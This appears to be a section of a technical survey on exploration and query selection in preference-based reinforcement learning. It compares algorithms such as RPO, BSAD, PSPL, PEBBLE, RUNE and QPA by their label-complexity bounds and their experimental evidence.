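The learner first explores with a bonus for rarely visited states and actions. It then selects questions from the states and actions in its data, separately for each time step. For each candidate question, it looks for two models of the teacher whose predictions differ as much as possible on that question but nearly match on all the questions selected so far. It adds the candidate with the largest difference to its list and repeats. This rule is similar to choosing the question with the highest uncertainty under a design matrix, but it also works for nonlinear models. The learner searches over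 recorded states and actions instead of pairs of policies. It doesn't need any answers to select the questions, so it can send the teacher the whole list at once.

For a linear or logistic model of the teacher, the number of questions is on the order of Hd²/Δ², which doesn't depend on ε. Once the learner knows every probability of the answer "good" to within Δ, it can tell whether each one is above or below one half, and so it knows every reward exactly. Any remaining suboptimality comes from errors in the estimated transitions, which more trajectories can reduce without more labels. In REGIME, by contrast, the weights can take any value and the estimate never becomes exact, so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 in the earlier example raises the number of labels from 10,000 to a million.

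The number of questions depends heavily on the margin Δ. With 2 features, d²/Δ² is about 44 questions per time step when Δ is 0.3, but 1,600 when Δ is 0.05. A single borderline action that divides the teacher's answers evenly violates the assumption. Kong and Yang can relax this condition somewhat and also allow several evenly spaced reward levels. But drift makes the cart's trajectory worse gradually, so any division of pushes into good and bad would be arbitrary.

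For problems with few states, the learner needs on the order of H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε exploration trajectories. The main term grows with S instead of S² because the learner only has to prepare for rewards that its model of the teacher can represent. The same reduction seemed possible earlier for a fine grid of linear rewards.

In a small simulation, Kong and Yang needed about 70 questions to reach an average error of 0.02, while a learner that did not select its questions needed about 200. With Δ = 0.05, reaching an error of 0.01 took about 150 questions and 2,000 steps in the environment. For a fixed number of questions, the error fell from 0.05 to 0.005 as Δ rose from 0.02 to 0.1. The experiment supports selecting questions carefully and confirms that the margin Δ matters. It doesn't test the value of reward-free exploration, because it compares two ways of asking questions.

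*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) considers a similar problem in which the data already exist. The learner can request reward labels for a limited number of states, then uses them to fit a reward model and train a policy without further exploration. It aims to choose the states whose labels lead to the final policy with the highest true value. Kong and Yang instead try to estimate the reward accurately everywhere in the data. When few labels are available, that could waste some on states that no good policy would visit.

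### Finding the best actions backwards

BSAD starts with the last time step, where an action has no later consequences, and works towards the first:

1. Use reward-free exploration to reach the different states at the current step as evenly as possible.
2. In each state, pick an action that might be the best and the challenger that looks most likely to beat it.
3. Take each action M times from that state, and afterwards follow the policy already found for the later steps.
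4. Show the annotator both batches of partial trajectories and ask which has the higher average reward.
5. Once one action in every state has reliably beaten all the others, fix these actions and move back one step.

The exploration in the first step does not use the labels, but the labels determine which actions the learner compares and when it moves on. BSAD is therefore pure exploration with a reward-free component, and the annotator has to be available throughout.

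Zhang and colleagues assume that the annotator always identifies the better batch, but even such an annotator can mislead the learner if each batch contains only one trajectory. Suppose a risky action earns a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and a reward of 0.9 otherwise, while a safe action always earns 1. The risky action has a higher expected reward, 1.81, but the safe one wins 90% of single comparisons. The risky action's batch wins if it contains at least one reward of 10, which has a probability of 34% with 4 trajectories and 52% with 7. BSAD therefore needs at least 7 trajectories per batch here to identify the better action.

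A reward model can avoid this problem when labels are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, because the frequency of each answer shows the size of the reward gap. An annotator who never makes mistakes reveals only which of two trajectories is better. Comparing batches of trajectories lets such an annotator show that an occasional 10 is worth the risk.

In general, Zhang and colleagues prove that batches on the order of D²/g² trajectories are large enough, where D is the largest possible reward of a trajectory and g is the smallest difference in value between the best action and another one. For D = 10 and g = 0.1, that is 10,000 trajectories in each batch. Their argument that judging a batch is not much harder than judging one trajectory assumes the batch is reasonably small. Nobody could watch the 20,000 trajectories in two batches of this size to give one answer, so the number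 of labels is a poor measure of the annotator's work in BSAD.

With batches of this size, BSAD finds the exact best policy with high probability after a number of trajectories on the order of

SA³H³D²·log(1/δ)/(g²p²).

Each state and step has a highest probability with which any policy can reach that state at that step, and p is the smallest of these probabilities. If transitions are very random, p can be as small as 1/S, which adds a factor of S² to the explicit linear factor of S. The bound also depends on states that hardly matter. If even the best policy reaches some state only once in a million attempts, the bound grows by a factor of a trillion. Jin and colleagues' method ignores such states because it accepts a small suboptimality.

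Zhang and colleagues tested BSAD on a two-step problem much like the risky and safe actions above. With batches of 2 or 4, it settled on the wrong action, as the calculation predicts. With larger batches, it found the best policy and learned almost as fast as Q-learning, a standard method that is given the true reward. It also outperformed P2R and a version of REGIME, and ran in 0.17 seconds, compared with their 5.9 and 4.6 seconds.

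This is one of the few experiments that include REGIME, since Zhan and colleagues' main results are theoretical, but it is weak evidence against the method. The tested version replaced the transition model with model-free exploration and trained its final policy with a different algorithm. The problem also has too few states for shared features to save many labels. The results do show that a learner can find a good policy from preferences without estimating a reward, at least when the annotator is perfect and there are few states.

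*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) extends the approach to more general problems and to preference models other than Bradley-Terry. Its algorithms make small changes to a policy, use people's preferences to estimate how much each change alters the policy's value, and update the policy accordingly. They need a polynomial number of trajectories and labels, but each update requires new labels, so the trajectories can't all be collected before labelling begins.

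## Exploring by optimizing randomly drawn rewards

REGIME plans all its comparisons in advance, but it has to find the most uncertain pair of policies, and nobody knows how to do this quickly in general. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid this search. Their learner draws a reward at random, trains a policy to maximize it using any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and compares that policy with the previous one.

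### Why the most uncertain policy is hard to find

A planner can treat each state separately when the reward is known, but the uncertainty of a policy depends on its average features over all trajectories, so the states must be considered together.

Suppose a cart starts in one of two places with equal probability and can drive one metre left or right. The only feature is how far right it moves, and we compare the cart's policy with one that stands still. If the cart goes right from both places, the average feature is 1. If it goes right from one and left from the other, the average is 0, so the uncertainty is zero even though the cart always moves. The best choice in one starting place therefore depends on the choice in the other, although no trajectory visits both.

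With n starting places and many features, each choice adds or subtracts a vector, and the learner has to make the sum as long as possible. There are 2ⁿ combinations. One version of this problem is max-cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Max-cut is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use occupancy measures to explain the difficulty. An occupancy measure lists how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state. The possible lists form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each corner is the occupancy measure of a policy that never acts at random. For a known reward, a policy's value is a linear function of its occupancy measure, so a corner that is better than all its neighbours is the best corner overall. A planner can find it by repeatedly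 moving to a better neighbouring corner.

Uncertainty is a convex function of the occupancy measure, so its maximum is also at a corner. However, a corner can be better than all its neighbours and still be far from the best. Maximizing a convex function over a polytope is NP-hard in general. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues credit Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2021) with showing that this problem arises even when the states can be listed in a table and the learner knows the transitions. Optimistic methods that minimize regret have the same difficulty, because they maximize estimated value plus an uncertainty bonus.

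We can get around the problem by writing the uncertainty in another way. For any feature difference x,

√(xᵀV⁻¹x) = the largest value of ⟨θ, x⟩ over all weights θ with θᵀVθ ≤ 1.

The most uncertain policy is therefore the best policy for some reward. If we knew which reward, ordinary reinforcement learning could find the policy. With two features, we could try a hundred rewards pointing in different directions, and one of them would be close to the right one. But the number of directions we would have to try grows exponentially with the number of features, so this is infeasible with 50 features.

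### Randomized Preference Optimization

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call their algorithm Randomized Preference Optimization, or RPO. A setting α, which is either 0 or 1, determines whether it does pure exploration or posterior sampling. With α = 0, each round works as follows:

1. Draw reward weights from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance β²V⁻¹. The draws vary most in the directions that earlier comparisons have tested least.
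2. Give these weights to an RL oracle, which returns a near-optimal policy for them.
3. Run this policy and the previous round's policy once each.
4. Ask the annotator which trajectory is better, and add the feature difference to V.
5. Fit the reward estimate to all the labels so far.

After T rounds, the learner averages its T reward estimates and asks the oracle for a policy that is near-optimal for the average.

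With α = 1, the Gaussian is centred on the current reward estimate instead of zero. The earlier example shows how much this matters. The true weights are (1, 0), so policy G = (1, 0) is good, O = (0.9, 0.1) is nearly as good, and T = (−1, 1) is terrible. Suppose V starts as the identity and the learner compares G with T 20 times. If the labels reflect the true gap of 2 between them, the best-fitting weights are about (0.8, −0.4). The table gives the probability that each policy is best for a random draw. It uses β = 3, which affects only the last row.

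| Centre of the draws | G | O | T | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, at the start | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0.00 |
| Zero, after 20 comparisons | 30% | 24% | 47% | 0.04 |
| Current estimate, after 20 comparisons | 80% | 20% | Under 1% | 0.98 |

Comparing G with T tests one direction well, so later draws vary more in the other direction, where O can be best. The probability of choosing O rises from 5% to 24% without using any labels. But the terrible policy is still chosen about half the time, because a Gaussian centred on zero is equally likely to produce a reward and its negative. A learner with α = 0 therefore trains policies to drop the pole as often as to balance it.

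Some comparisons in the example are also wasted. At the start, two successive draws lead to the same policy 45% of the time, and comparing a policy with itself gives no information here because a policy produces the same features every time it runs. In most real tasks, two runs of the same policy differ somewhat, so these comparisons still give a little information.

### Why the labels can wait

The pseudocode shows why the labels don't affect which policies the learner runs when α = 0. The first step multiplies the reward estimate by α, which removes it. The Gaussian then depends only on V, which contains no labels, and on β, which depends on the number of rounds and on constants fixed in advance. The oracle receives only the weights drawn from this Gaussian.

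If all the labels arrive after the last round, the learner can fit the first estimate to the first label, the second to the first two labels, and so on, then average them as before. The final policy has the same distribution as if the annotator had answered during the run. As with REGIME, a second annotator could label the same trajectories.

The learner doesn't need to know β very well, because multiplying all the drawn weights by the same positive number changes the reward but not the policy that maximizes it. β therefore affects only how accurate the oracle has to be relative to the size of the reward. When α = 1, however, β determines how far the draws stray from the current estimate, so a poor choice leads to too much or too little exploration.

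### Why random draws are enough

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.5 that, with high probability, the final policy's suboptimality after T rounds is at most on the order of √(κd³/T), ignoring logarithmic factors. About κd³/ε² rounds, with one label each, are therefore enough to reach a suboptimality of ε.

The final policy is nearly optimal for the averaged estimate, so it can be much worse than the best policy only if the estimated reward gap between the two is wrong. In each round, the error in this estimate is at most β times the square root of the pair's uncertainty. The proof replaces this pair with the most uncertain pair, since nobody knows in advance which policy is best.

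If two policies are far apart, at least one of them must be far from the previous round's policy. By the triangle inequality, the square root of the uncertainty between any two policies is at most twice its largest value between any policy and the previous one. The learner can therefore use the previous policy as one side of the comparison and search for only one new policy.

For each reward, consider how much better its best policy is than the previous policy. This gap is a convex function of the reward weights, so over an ellipsoid it is largest on the boundary. The gap is at least as large for any weights beyond the plane that touches the ellipsoid at that point. A Gaussian draw lands beyond the plane with probability 16%, whatever the number of features. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use a simpler lower bound of 1/(4√(eπ)), or about 8.6%. Random draws therefore do at least as well as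 the intractable search for the largest gap in a fixed share of the rounds. As a result, the largest uncertainty can't stay much above the average uncertainty for the policy pairs that the learner runs.

As in the analysis of REGIME, the elliptical potential lemma shows that the uncertainties of all T compared pairs add up to roughly d, ignoring logarithms. Their average is therefore about d/T, and the average of their square roots is at most about √(d/T).

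The error bound β contributes a factor of √(κd). The random draws contribute another √d, because a Gaussian draw in d dimensions is typically about √d times as long as the ellipsoid's radius. Multiplying these by √(d/T) gives √(κd³/T). (The learner observes single trajectories instead of average features, and the proof uses a concentration inequality to handle the difference.)

The rate omits large constants. The probability of 8.6% alone multiplies the required number of labels by about 137, and using the exact 16% would reduce that factor to 40. Averaging the estimates seems unnecessary. Uncertainty never increases as data accumulate, so nearly the same argument applies to the last estimate, which uses all the labels.

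### Comparing the guarantees

REGIME needs κ²d²/ε² labels, so RPO needs fewer when κ is larger than the number of features. For ε = 0.1, leaving out constants, logarithms and powers of the horizon, the two bounds give these figures.

| Features | Largest reward gap | Labels with REGIME | Labels with RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 million | 120,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 26 million | 510 million |
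| 100 | 5 | 23 billion | 15 billion |

The better dependence on κ comes from the tighter confidence ellipsoid, not from the random draws. With the same ellipsoid, REGIME would probably need d times fewer labels than RPO in every row. RPO's extra factor of d is the tradeoff for using a method that a computer can run.

The label count also omits most of RPO's interaction with the environment. The oracle may need many trajectories to train each policy, and RPO calls it in every round. With 100 states, 2 actions, 2 features and a largest gap of 1, if each call starts from scratch and needs SA/ε² trajectories, it uses 20,000 at ε = 0.1, so 4,000 calls use 80 million. RPO requires the oracle to be accurate to 1/√T, which takes even more trajectories.

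Reward-free exploration can reduce the number of trajectories needed. The learner could explore once, using about S²A/ε² (2 million) trajectories, and then plan for every drawn reward from the same data. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call this theoretically efficient, but point out that practical algorithms usually optimize one policy for one reward. They leave open whether a reward-free oracle would work in practice.

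Pure exploration (α = 0) compares less favourably with posterior sampling (α = 1). If we draw one of posterior sampling's policies at random, the bound on its average suboptimality has the same rate as Theorem 3.5. Posterior sampling also performs reasonably during training, while the regret with α = 0 can grow linearly in T.

Pure exploration still has some advantages. The guarantee in Theorem 3.5 holds with high probability for one specific policy, rather than for the average over a random draw, and only the α = 0 version allows all the labelling to be done at the end. But the theory does not show that ignoring the estimated reward leads to a better final policy. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the two goals need separate algorithms.

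### Collecting labels in batches

With α = 1, the annotator has to answer in every round, and many of the questions are uninformative. A second algorithm, LRPO-OD (lazy RPO with optimal design), deals with both problems:

1. Draw weights around the latest estimate, train a policy and run it alongside the best policy for that estimate. Store the pair without asking for a label.
2. Repeat until the stored pairs, if all of them were labelled, would multiply the determinant of the design matrix by more than 1 + C, where C is a positive constant.
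3. Choose pairs greedily from the stored batch, by D-optimal design. Stop when the determinant is as large as it would be with one label per pair, or when there are as many labels as pairs.
4. Collect these labels in parallel, update the estimate and start a new batch.

The number of updates grows only with the logarithm of T. For two features, C = 1, a regularization constant close to 1 and trajectory features of length at most 1, the formula gives at most 18 updates in 1,000 rounds.

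Step 3 saves labels when a batch contains redundant pairs. If half the pairs compare G with T and the other half compare a policy with itself, the greedy method skips the second half and reaches the target determinant with half the labels. But Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a result by Sekhari and others that, in the worst case, any method with regret on the order of √T needs a number of labels proportional to T.

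Waiting for a batch increases the regret bound by a factor of √(1 + C), or about 1.4 for C = 1, and the greedy selection adds another constant. But the theorem covers only regret with draws centred on the estimate. There is no corresponding result for the final policy of a lazy learner with α = 0. The printed algorithm also uses the best policy for the current estimate as one side of every comparison. If a pure-exploration version did the same, the labels would influence half of the trajectories it collects.

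### Balancing a pole with 150 labels

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their algorithms on a cart-pole task in Nvidia's Isaac Lab simulator, with the built-in reward in place of a human annotator. PPO, a widely used policy-training algorithm, served as the RL oracle.

Each run had 30 rounds, with 30 steps of PPO training per round. To reduce noise, the learner sampled five trajectories of 150 time steps from each of the two policies in a round, which gave five comparisons per round and at most 150 labels per run. The experimenters tested three versions, each with α = 0 and α = 1: RPO, a lazy version that labels every stored pair, and LRPO-OD. They repeated each run with 10 random seeds.

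With α = 0, all three versions produced final policies competitive with one that PPO trained directly on the true reward. LRPO-OD used the fewest labels. During training, however, the policies earned little true reward, as expected when the learner optimizes random rewards, so a user who watched only the training runs might well conclude that the method had failed.

With α = 1, all three versions also performed competitively with PPO on the true reward, and here the charts show the policies' performance during training. LRPO-OD performed best and again used significantly fewer labels than RPO. Both settings came close to PPO, so the experiment doesn't show that pure exploration improves the final policy, and the pure exploration policies performed badly during training.

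The baseline queried the true reward 4,915,200 times, while RPO used at most 150 preference labels. This is much less work if a person has to provide the feedback. But a reward query in a simulator takes almost no effort, and the comparison doesn't measure how long each learner had to train.

The preference learner probably trained on much more data than the baseline. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues calculate the baseline's queries as 24 × 4,096 × 50, which looks like 24 time steps in each of 4,096 parallel simulations for 50 PPO steps. RPO used 30 × 30 = 900 PPO steps. If each step used the same amount of data, RPO trained on about 88 million time steps, 18 times as many as the baseline. A full run in the simulator still took just under three minutes on one computer with a single graphics card, but a physical cart would have needed to run all the extra trials in real time.

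The task was also favourable because the true reward was a weighted sum of features that the learner already knew, so the labels only had to determine the weights. The experiment did not include a learner that optimizes its current reward estimate without added randomness, and such a learner might also have found a good policy with 150 labels. The result shows that the algorithms work on a simple task with simulated feedback, but not that they work because of deliberate exploration.

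### Starting with labels from an imperfect rater

RPO starts without any labels, but many real projects already have a set of previously collected preferences. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) study how to supplement such a data set with new comparisons. Their algorithm is Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL).

PSPL models two weaknesses of the rater who labeled the data. Deliberateness measures how consistently the rater follows their own opinion. At zero the answers are random, and at very high values the rater always picks the trajectory they consider better. Knowledgeability measures how close that opinion is to the true reward. The rater has their own reward weights, which equal the true weights plus Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of one over the knowledgeability.

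In the original cart example, the true weight on drift is −1. At a knowledgeability of 1, about 16% of raters would have a positive weight, meaning they like drift. A highly deliberate rater of this kind would give consistent labels that wrongly favor drift. Asking the same rater more questions would only estimate their mistaken weight more precisely.

The learner begins with a Gaussian prior over the reward weights and a separate prior over the transition probabilities, then updates both with the existing data. After that, each episode works as follows:

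1. Draw two sets of reward weights and two sets of transition probabilities from the current posterior.
2. Compute the best policy for each of the two imagined problems.
3. Run both policies once in the real environment and ask the rater to compare the trajectories.
4. Update the posterior for the reward and the transitions.

At the end, the learner returns the best policy for the most probable reward and transitions. Because it plans inside the sampled problems, each episode takes only two real trajectories, whereas RPO may need thousands for each call to its oracle.

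The labels affect which policies PSPL runs, and as the posterior narrows, the learner increasingly runs policies it expects to be good. PSPL therefore belongs with posterior sampling by the two questions we used to classify methods. Agnihotri and colleagues call it pure exploration because they judge it only by its final policy.

Agnihotri and colleagues motivate their setting by noting that developers usually collect preferences in fixed batches and can manage only a little online interaction. But PSPL uses each answer to choose the next pair of policies, so the rater has to be available throughout. RPO with α = 0 would suit a single batch of labels better.

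The algorithm's comparisons can also become repetitive. If one policy has a 90% posterior probability of being best, both draws select it in 81% of episodes. The two trajectories may still differ because transitions are random, but the algorithm doesn't require the learner to compare that policy with a strong alternative.

### A guarantee that needs caution

Agnihotri and colleagues give a bound on the expected suboptimality of PSPL's final policy. Without constants and logarithms it is

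√(δ₂·S²AH³/K),

where K is the number of online episodes and δ₂ bounds the probability that a policy built from the existing data alone is not optimal. To build this policy, they count how often each action appears in preferred trajectories, subtract how often it appears in rejected ones, and choose the action with the highest difference in each state. According to the theorem, δ₂ falls exponentially with the number of existing labelled pairs.

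The bound contains neither the number of features nor κ, which is surprising for a learner that has to infer a reward from comparisons. The reason seems to be a gap in the proof, where the comparison between a sampled problem and the true one includes the error in the transition probabilities but not the error in the reward. In a problem with one state and one step, there are no transitions to learn, so the proof would imply zero error before the rater had answered any questions.

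The analysis of the existing labels has a related problem. It bounds the probability that a label contradicts the rater's own opinion, so a rater who consistently likes drift would count as reliable. The printed bound improves as the rater becomes less knowledgeable, apparently because of a sign error. If the bound were 10%, the theorem would give a δ₂ of about 10⁻⁷⁹ for 1,000 existing pairs. Online exploration would then be pointless, but Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from their experiments that it is necessary.

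The experiments are therefore better evidence for PSPL than the theorem.

### PSPL in simulation and image generation

The experiments use an approximate version of PSPL because the exact posterior has no simple formula. The learner keeps each online label with probability 0.75 and each existing label with probability 0.6, shifts the prior by a random amount, and finds the best fit. It repeats this with new random choices to get a second fit, and uses the two fits in place of the two draws from the posterior.

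Agnihotri and colleagues tested PSPL on two standard problems. In RiverSwim, a swimmer has to move against a current to reach a large reward. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The main comparison used 1,000 existing pairs from a rater with a deliberateness of 10 and a knowledgeability of 50. PSPL had lower regret than two earlier methods, the optimistic algorithm LPbRL and Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS). It also did better than DPO and IPO, which train only on the existing data.

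These comparisons favour PSPL in some respects. LPbRL received none of the existing data, because its designers had not specified how to use them. With a knowledgeability of 50, the rater's weights are typically wrong by only 0.02, so the rater was nearly perfect. DPS did start from the existing data and also uses posterior sampling, so PSPL's lead over it may come from PSPL's model of the rater rather than from better exploration.

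Other runs varied the rater. The regret fell substantially as the rater became more deliberate or more knowledgeable, and as the number of existing pairs increased. Even with a mediocre rater, whose deliberateness was 5, more data helped. (Each of these results averages five runs.)

The learner must know how good the rater is, which would usually be a problem in practice. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest estimating deliberateness from the data, for example by maximum likelihood. Knowledgeability is harder to estimate because one rater's data contain only one set of mistaken weights, which isn't enough to tell how much such weights vary. They therefore tested PSPL with wrong values for both quantities, and also with a rater who always chose the trajectory they considered better instead of following the Bradley-Terry model. Wrong values made performance worse, but PSPL still outperformed the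 other methods in every test.

The last experiment used Pick-a-Pic, which contains more than 500,000 human choices between pairs of generated images, covering about 35,000 prompts. These image generators start from noise and remove it in steps, so Agnihotri and colleagues treated the 50 steps that produce one image as a trajectory. The reward estimate used only three features: how well the image matches the prompt, the size of the predicted noise and the step's position in the sequence.

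In the paper's examples, PSPL produced images with a higher final reward than DPS. LPbRL required too much computation to run. The reward combined two automatic scores, with weights of 0.7 for a model trained on human preferences and 0.3 for an aesthetic score, so the experiment did not test whether people preferred the new images. It shows that PSPL can run on a large generative model, but it is a much weaker test of the final policy than the two simulated problems, where the experimenters know the true reward.

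## Unsupervised exploration before preference learning in simulated control

The guarantees for reward-free exploration require a small number of states or known features. A simulated four-legged robot has neither, since its state consists of 58 continuous measurements and its policy and reward estimate are neural networks. The robot can still explore before anyone labels its behaviour, but no theorem guarantees how much it will cover. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) introduced a simple method for this kind of exploration that much later work has copied. The aim was to make the first clips shown to annotators visibly different from one another.

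### A bonus for being far from past states

PEBBLE starts with a phase that uses no labels. The learner tries to maximize the entropy of the states it visits,

H = −Σ p(s)·log p(s),

where p(s) is the share of its time spent in state s. Entropy is highest when the visits are spread evenly. With continuous states we can't count visits, so PEBBLE estimates the entropy from distances. The learner receives a bonus of

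log ‖s − s_k‖

for reaching state s, where s_k is the k-th nearest state in its stored experience. It scales the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation and trains on it as if it were a reward.

Suppose the cart's position is its whole state, k is 1, and the cart has visited 0, 0.1 and 0.2 metres. Moving to 0.3 earns a reward of log 0.1, or −2.3, while moving to 2 earns log 1.8, or 0.6. Once the cart has also visited 1.9, moving to 2 earns only −2.3, so the learner has to go elsewhere for a higher reward.

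A learner that maximizes entropy can miss a rare but important state, such as the last moment at which a push can save the pole, with almost no loss of entropy. If it visits 1,000 states equally often and then drops one, the entropy falls only from 6.908 to 6.907. Li and colleagues' reward-agnostic method instead maximizes a sum of logarithms, which would fall to negative infinity after the same omission. The distances between states also depend on the units of measurement, so a fast-spinning joint may produce a larger exploration reward than a change of posture that an annotator would notice.

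The first phase lasts 10,000 time steps, or about ten episodes. After that, PEBBLE follows the usual feedback loop. It trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience as well as new trajectories. This reduces the amount of new data needed, but the stored rewards become outdated when the reward estimate changes. A step stored with an estimated reward of 0.8 might get −0.2 after the next batch of labels, and SAC would keep learning from the 0.8. PEBBLE therefore recomputes the reward of every stored step after each update to the reward estimate.

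### What the first phase adds

In the main experiments, a program answered the comparisons using the true reward. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels earned as much true reward as SAC trained directly on that reward. Preference PPO, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six robot-arm tasks, using between 2,500 and 50,000 labels.

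Lee and colleagues tested the effect of the initial exploration phase by removing it on Quadruped-walk, a four-legged walking task. They gave each version 1,400 labels and ran it ten times. Without exploration, the robot learned more slowly and ended with a lower true reward. Relabelling the stored experience also helped significantly. The paper shows these results as curves without final scores, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

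The ablation doesn't show that better comparisons caused the improvement, because the first phase also gives the learner a policy that already moves and stored experience for SAC to reuse. Adding the phase to Preference PPO, which can't reuse old experience, still improved results on Quadruped-walk and the two-legged Walker-walk. The stored experience is therefore not the whole explanation, but the better starting policy might be. A cleaner test would show annotators the exploratory clips and then train a policy from scratch.

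Exploration also supplies only a small part of the labelled data. On Quadruped-walk, the annotator answers 70 questions at a time, so at most the first 5% of the labels can come purely from the first phase. After that, the policy is trained for high estimated reward. PEBBLE briefly collects data without rewards and then does ordinary preference learning, so its results don't measure how well a learner would do if it explored throughout.

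### Flawed annotators

The same three researchers, with Anca Dragan, built the B-Pref benchmark, which includes the flawed simulated annotators described in the first section. One of these annotators calls a tie when the rewards of two clips differ by less than 10% of what an average clip earns under the current policy, so the threshold changes with the learner's performance. If the policy earns 500 in an episode of 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip earns 25 on average, and the threshold is 2.5. Another annotator skips pairs in which both clips earn less than this threshold.

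Ties and skipped pairs helped on Quadruped-walk, possibly because an annotator who must always choose gives a firm answer about two clips that are almost equally good, and the reward estimate then exaggerates the difference. Wrong labels were the main problem, and a standard remedy, which trains the estimate to be at most 95% confident in any answer, helped only slightly. The results for the short-sighted annotator appear only in charts, without discussion. All the learners in this comparison started with the entropy phase, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether exploration makes wrong labels more or less harmful.

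B-Pref also compared ways of choosing which stored clips to label. On the four-legged robot, the best rules picked pairs whose label the reward estimate could not predict, or on which several estimates disagreed. A rule that spread the pairs as widely as possible across states, without using the labels, did no better than random choice. This seems to be only limited evidence against label-free selection, because the rule measured distances between raw states, not between features that matter for the reward. D-optimal design might do better with good features.

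When the annotator could declare ties, the uncertainty-based rules led to more ties than the other rules but still produced better policies. We would expect the extra ties, because pairs with an unpredictable answer are often close in reward. The timing of the questions mattered less, as doubling or halving the size of the first batches made no large difference on most tasks.

### Exploration that continues during training

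PEBBLE stops exploring deliberately when the labels arrive. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, continue with a method called RUNE. It fits three reward networks to the same labels, each with a different random start, and trains the policy on

mean of the three estimates + β_t · (their standard deviation).

The three networks' predictions tend to differ for behaviour unlike any in the labelled clips, so the bonus steers the policy towards such behaviour. The weight β_t starts at 0.05 and shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step. It halves about every 6,900 steps at the middle of the three decay rates that Liang and colleagues tried.

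RUNE's policy pursues high estimated reward while it explores, so RUNE is not pure exploration. Its bonus is also small, staying below 0.06 with three networks because each reward estimate lies between −1 and 1. Suppose one action has an estimated reward of 0.5 and a disagreement of 0.1, and another has 0.3 and 0.9. With the bonus they score 0.505 and 0.345, so the policy still favors the familiar action. The bonus mostly affects choices between actions with similar estimated rewards, which puts RUNE with the optimistic methods in our earlier classification.

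The next table gives success rates on robot-arm tasks, averaged over five runs, at the smaller of each task's two label budgets. Both versions begin with PEBBLE's entropy phase.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Door Close | 500 | 80% | 100% |
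| Window Close | 500 | 86% | 99% |

RUNE was at least as good in every comparison, including those with the larger budgets, but some of the differences depend on very few runs. On Door Close, PEBBLE's mean of 80% has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. Liang and colleagues also tried several decay rates and reported the best, which may have favoured RUNE because a single failed run can change the average by 20 points.

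In the RUNE experiments, bonuses that ignore the labels, including an entropy bonus that stays on throughout training, also sped up learning on various tasks, though less than RUNE did. Exploration guided by the labels therefore seems to work better here than exploration guided only by novelty, which is the opposite of what we would expect if reward-free collection were always better.

RUNE's reward estimates were also closer to the true reward on Door Open. Liang and colleagues measured this using states and actions from a random policy, to cover a wide range of behaviour. But a robot that has learned to open a door no longer behaves randomly, so the estimates could be accurate on average in this test and still be inaccurate for the states and actions of the trained policy.

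### Labels the policy can't use

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object to most existing selection rules for this reason. These rules select clips to improve the reward estimate overall as much as possible. Many of those clips show behaviour that the current policy no longer produces, so the answers improve the estimate where it has little effect on training.

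The first example of the problem is a point that has to move from (1, 1) to (10, 10) on a plane. The learner receives only eight labels, each comparing two clips of five steps. Random selection and selection by disagreement mostly picked clips from places that the current policy rarely visited. Choosing among the most recent clips led to much faster learning.

Their method, QPA, makes three changes to PEBBLE:

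1. It picks clips at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten.
2. It draws half of the training data for SAC from those recent trajectories and half from the whole store.
3. It cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs and gives them the same label.

The next table shows the average true reward per episode at the end of training, across five runs. SURF extends PEBBLE by also training on its own high-confidence predictions for unlabelled pairs.

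| Task | Labels | SAC on the true reward | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 100 | 949 | 389 | 611 | 803 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 812 | 521 | 462 | 653 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 925 | 491 | 458 | 670 |
| Humanoid-stand | 5,000 | 503 | 28 | 45 | 79 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 503 | 385 | 333 | 467 |

QPA has the highest average of the three preference learners on every task. The evidence is strong for Walker-walk, where its lead over PEBBLE is 414 and the standard deviations are 133 and 163. On Quadruped-walk the lead is 179, but both standard deviations are about 300, so five runs are too few to tell which method is better. QPA also did better than PEBBLE on Cheetah-run with 100 labels from two people.

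The table doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of clips, because QPA includes two other changes. Hu and colleagues also ran PEBBLE with only the clip selection changed, on two walker tasks and Cheetah-run, and it improved considerably. In another test, they took 20% or 50% of QPA's clips from the whole store of experience, and performance declined. They conclude that exploring through the choice of questions can waste labels.

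The last test is weaker evidence against exploration than it sounds. It shows that recent behaviour is more useful to label than old behaviour, which makes up most of the store and comes from earlier, worse policies. But the learner never sought out new behaviour to test its reward estimate, so the test did not measure whether labelling such behaviour would help.

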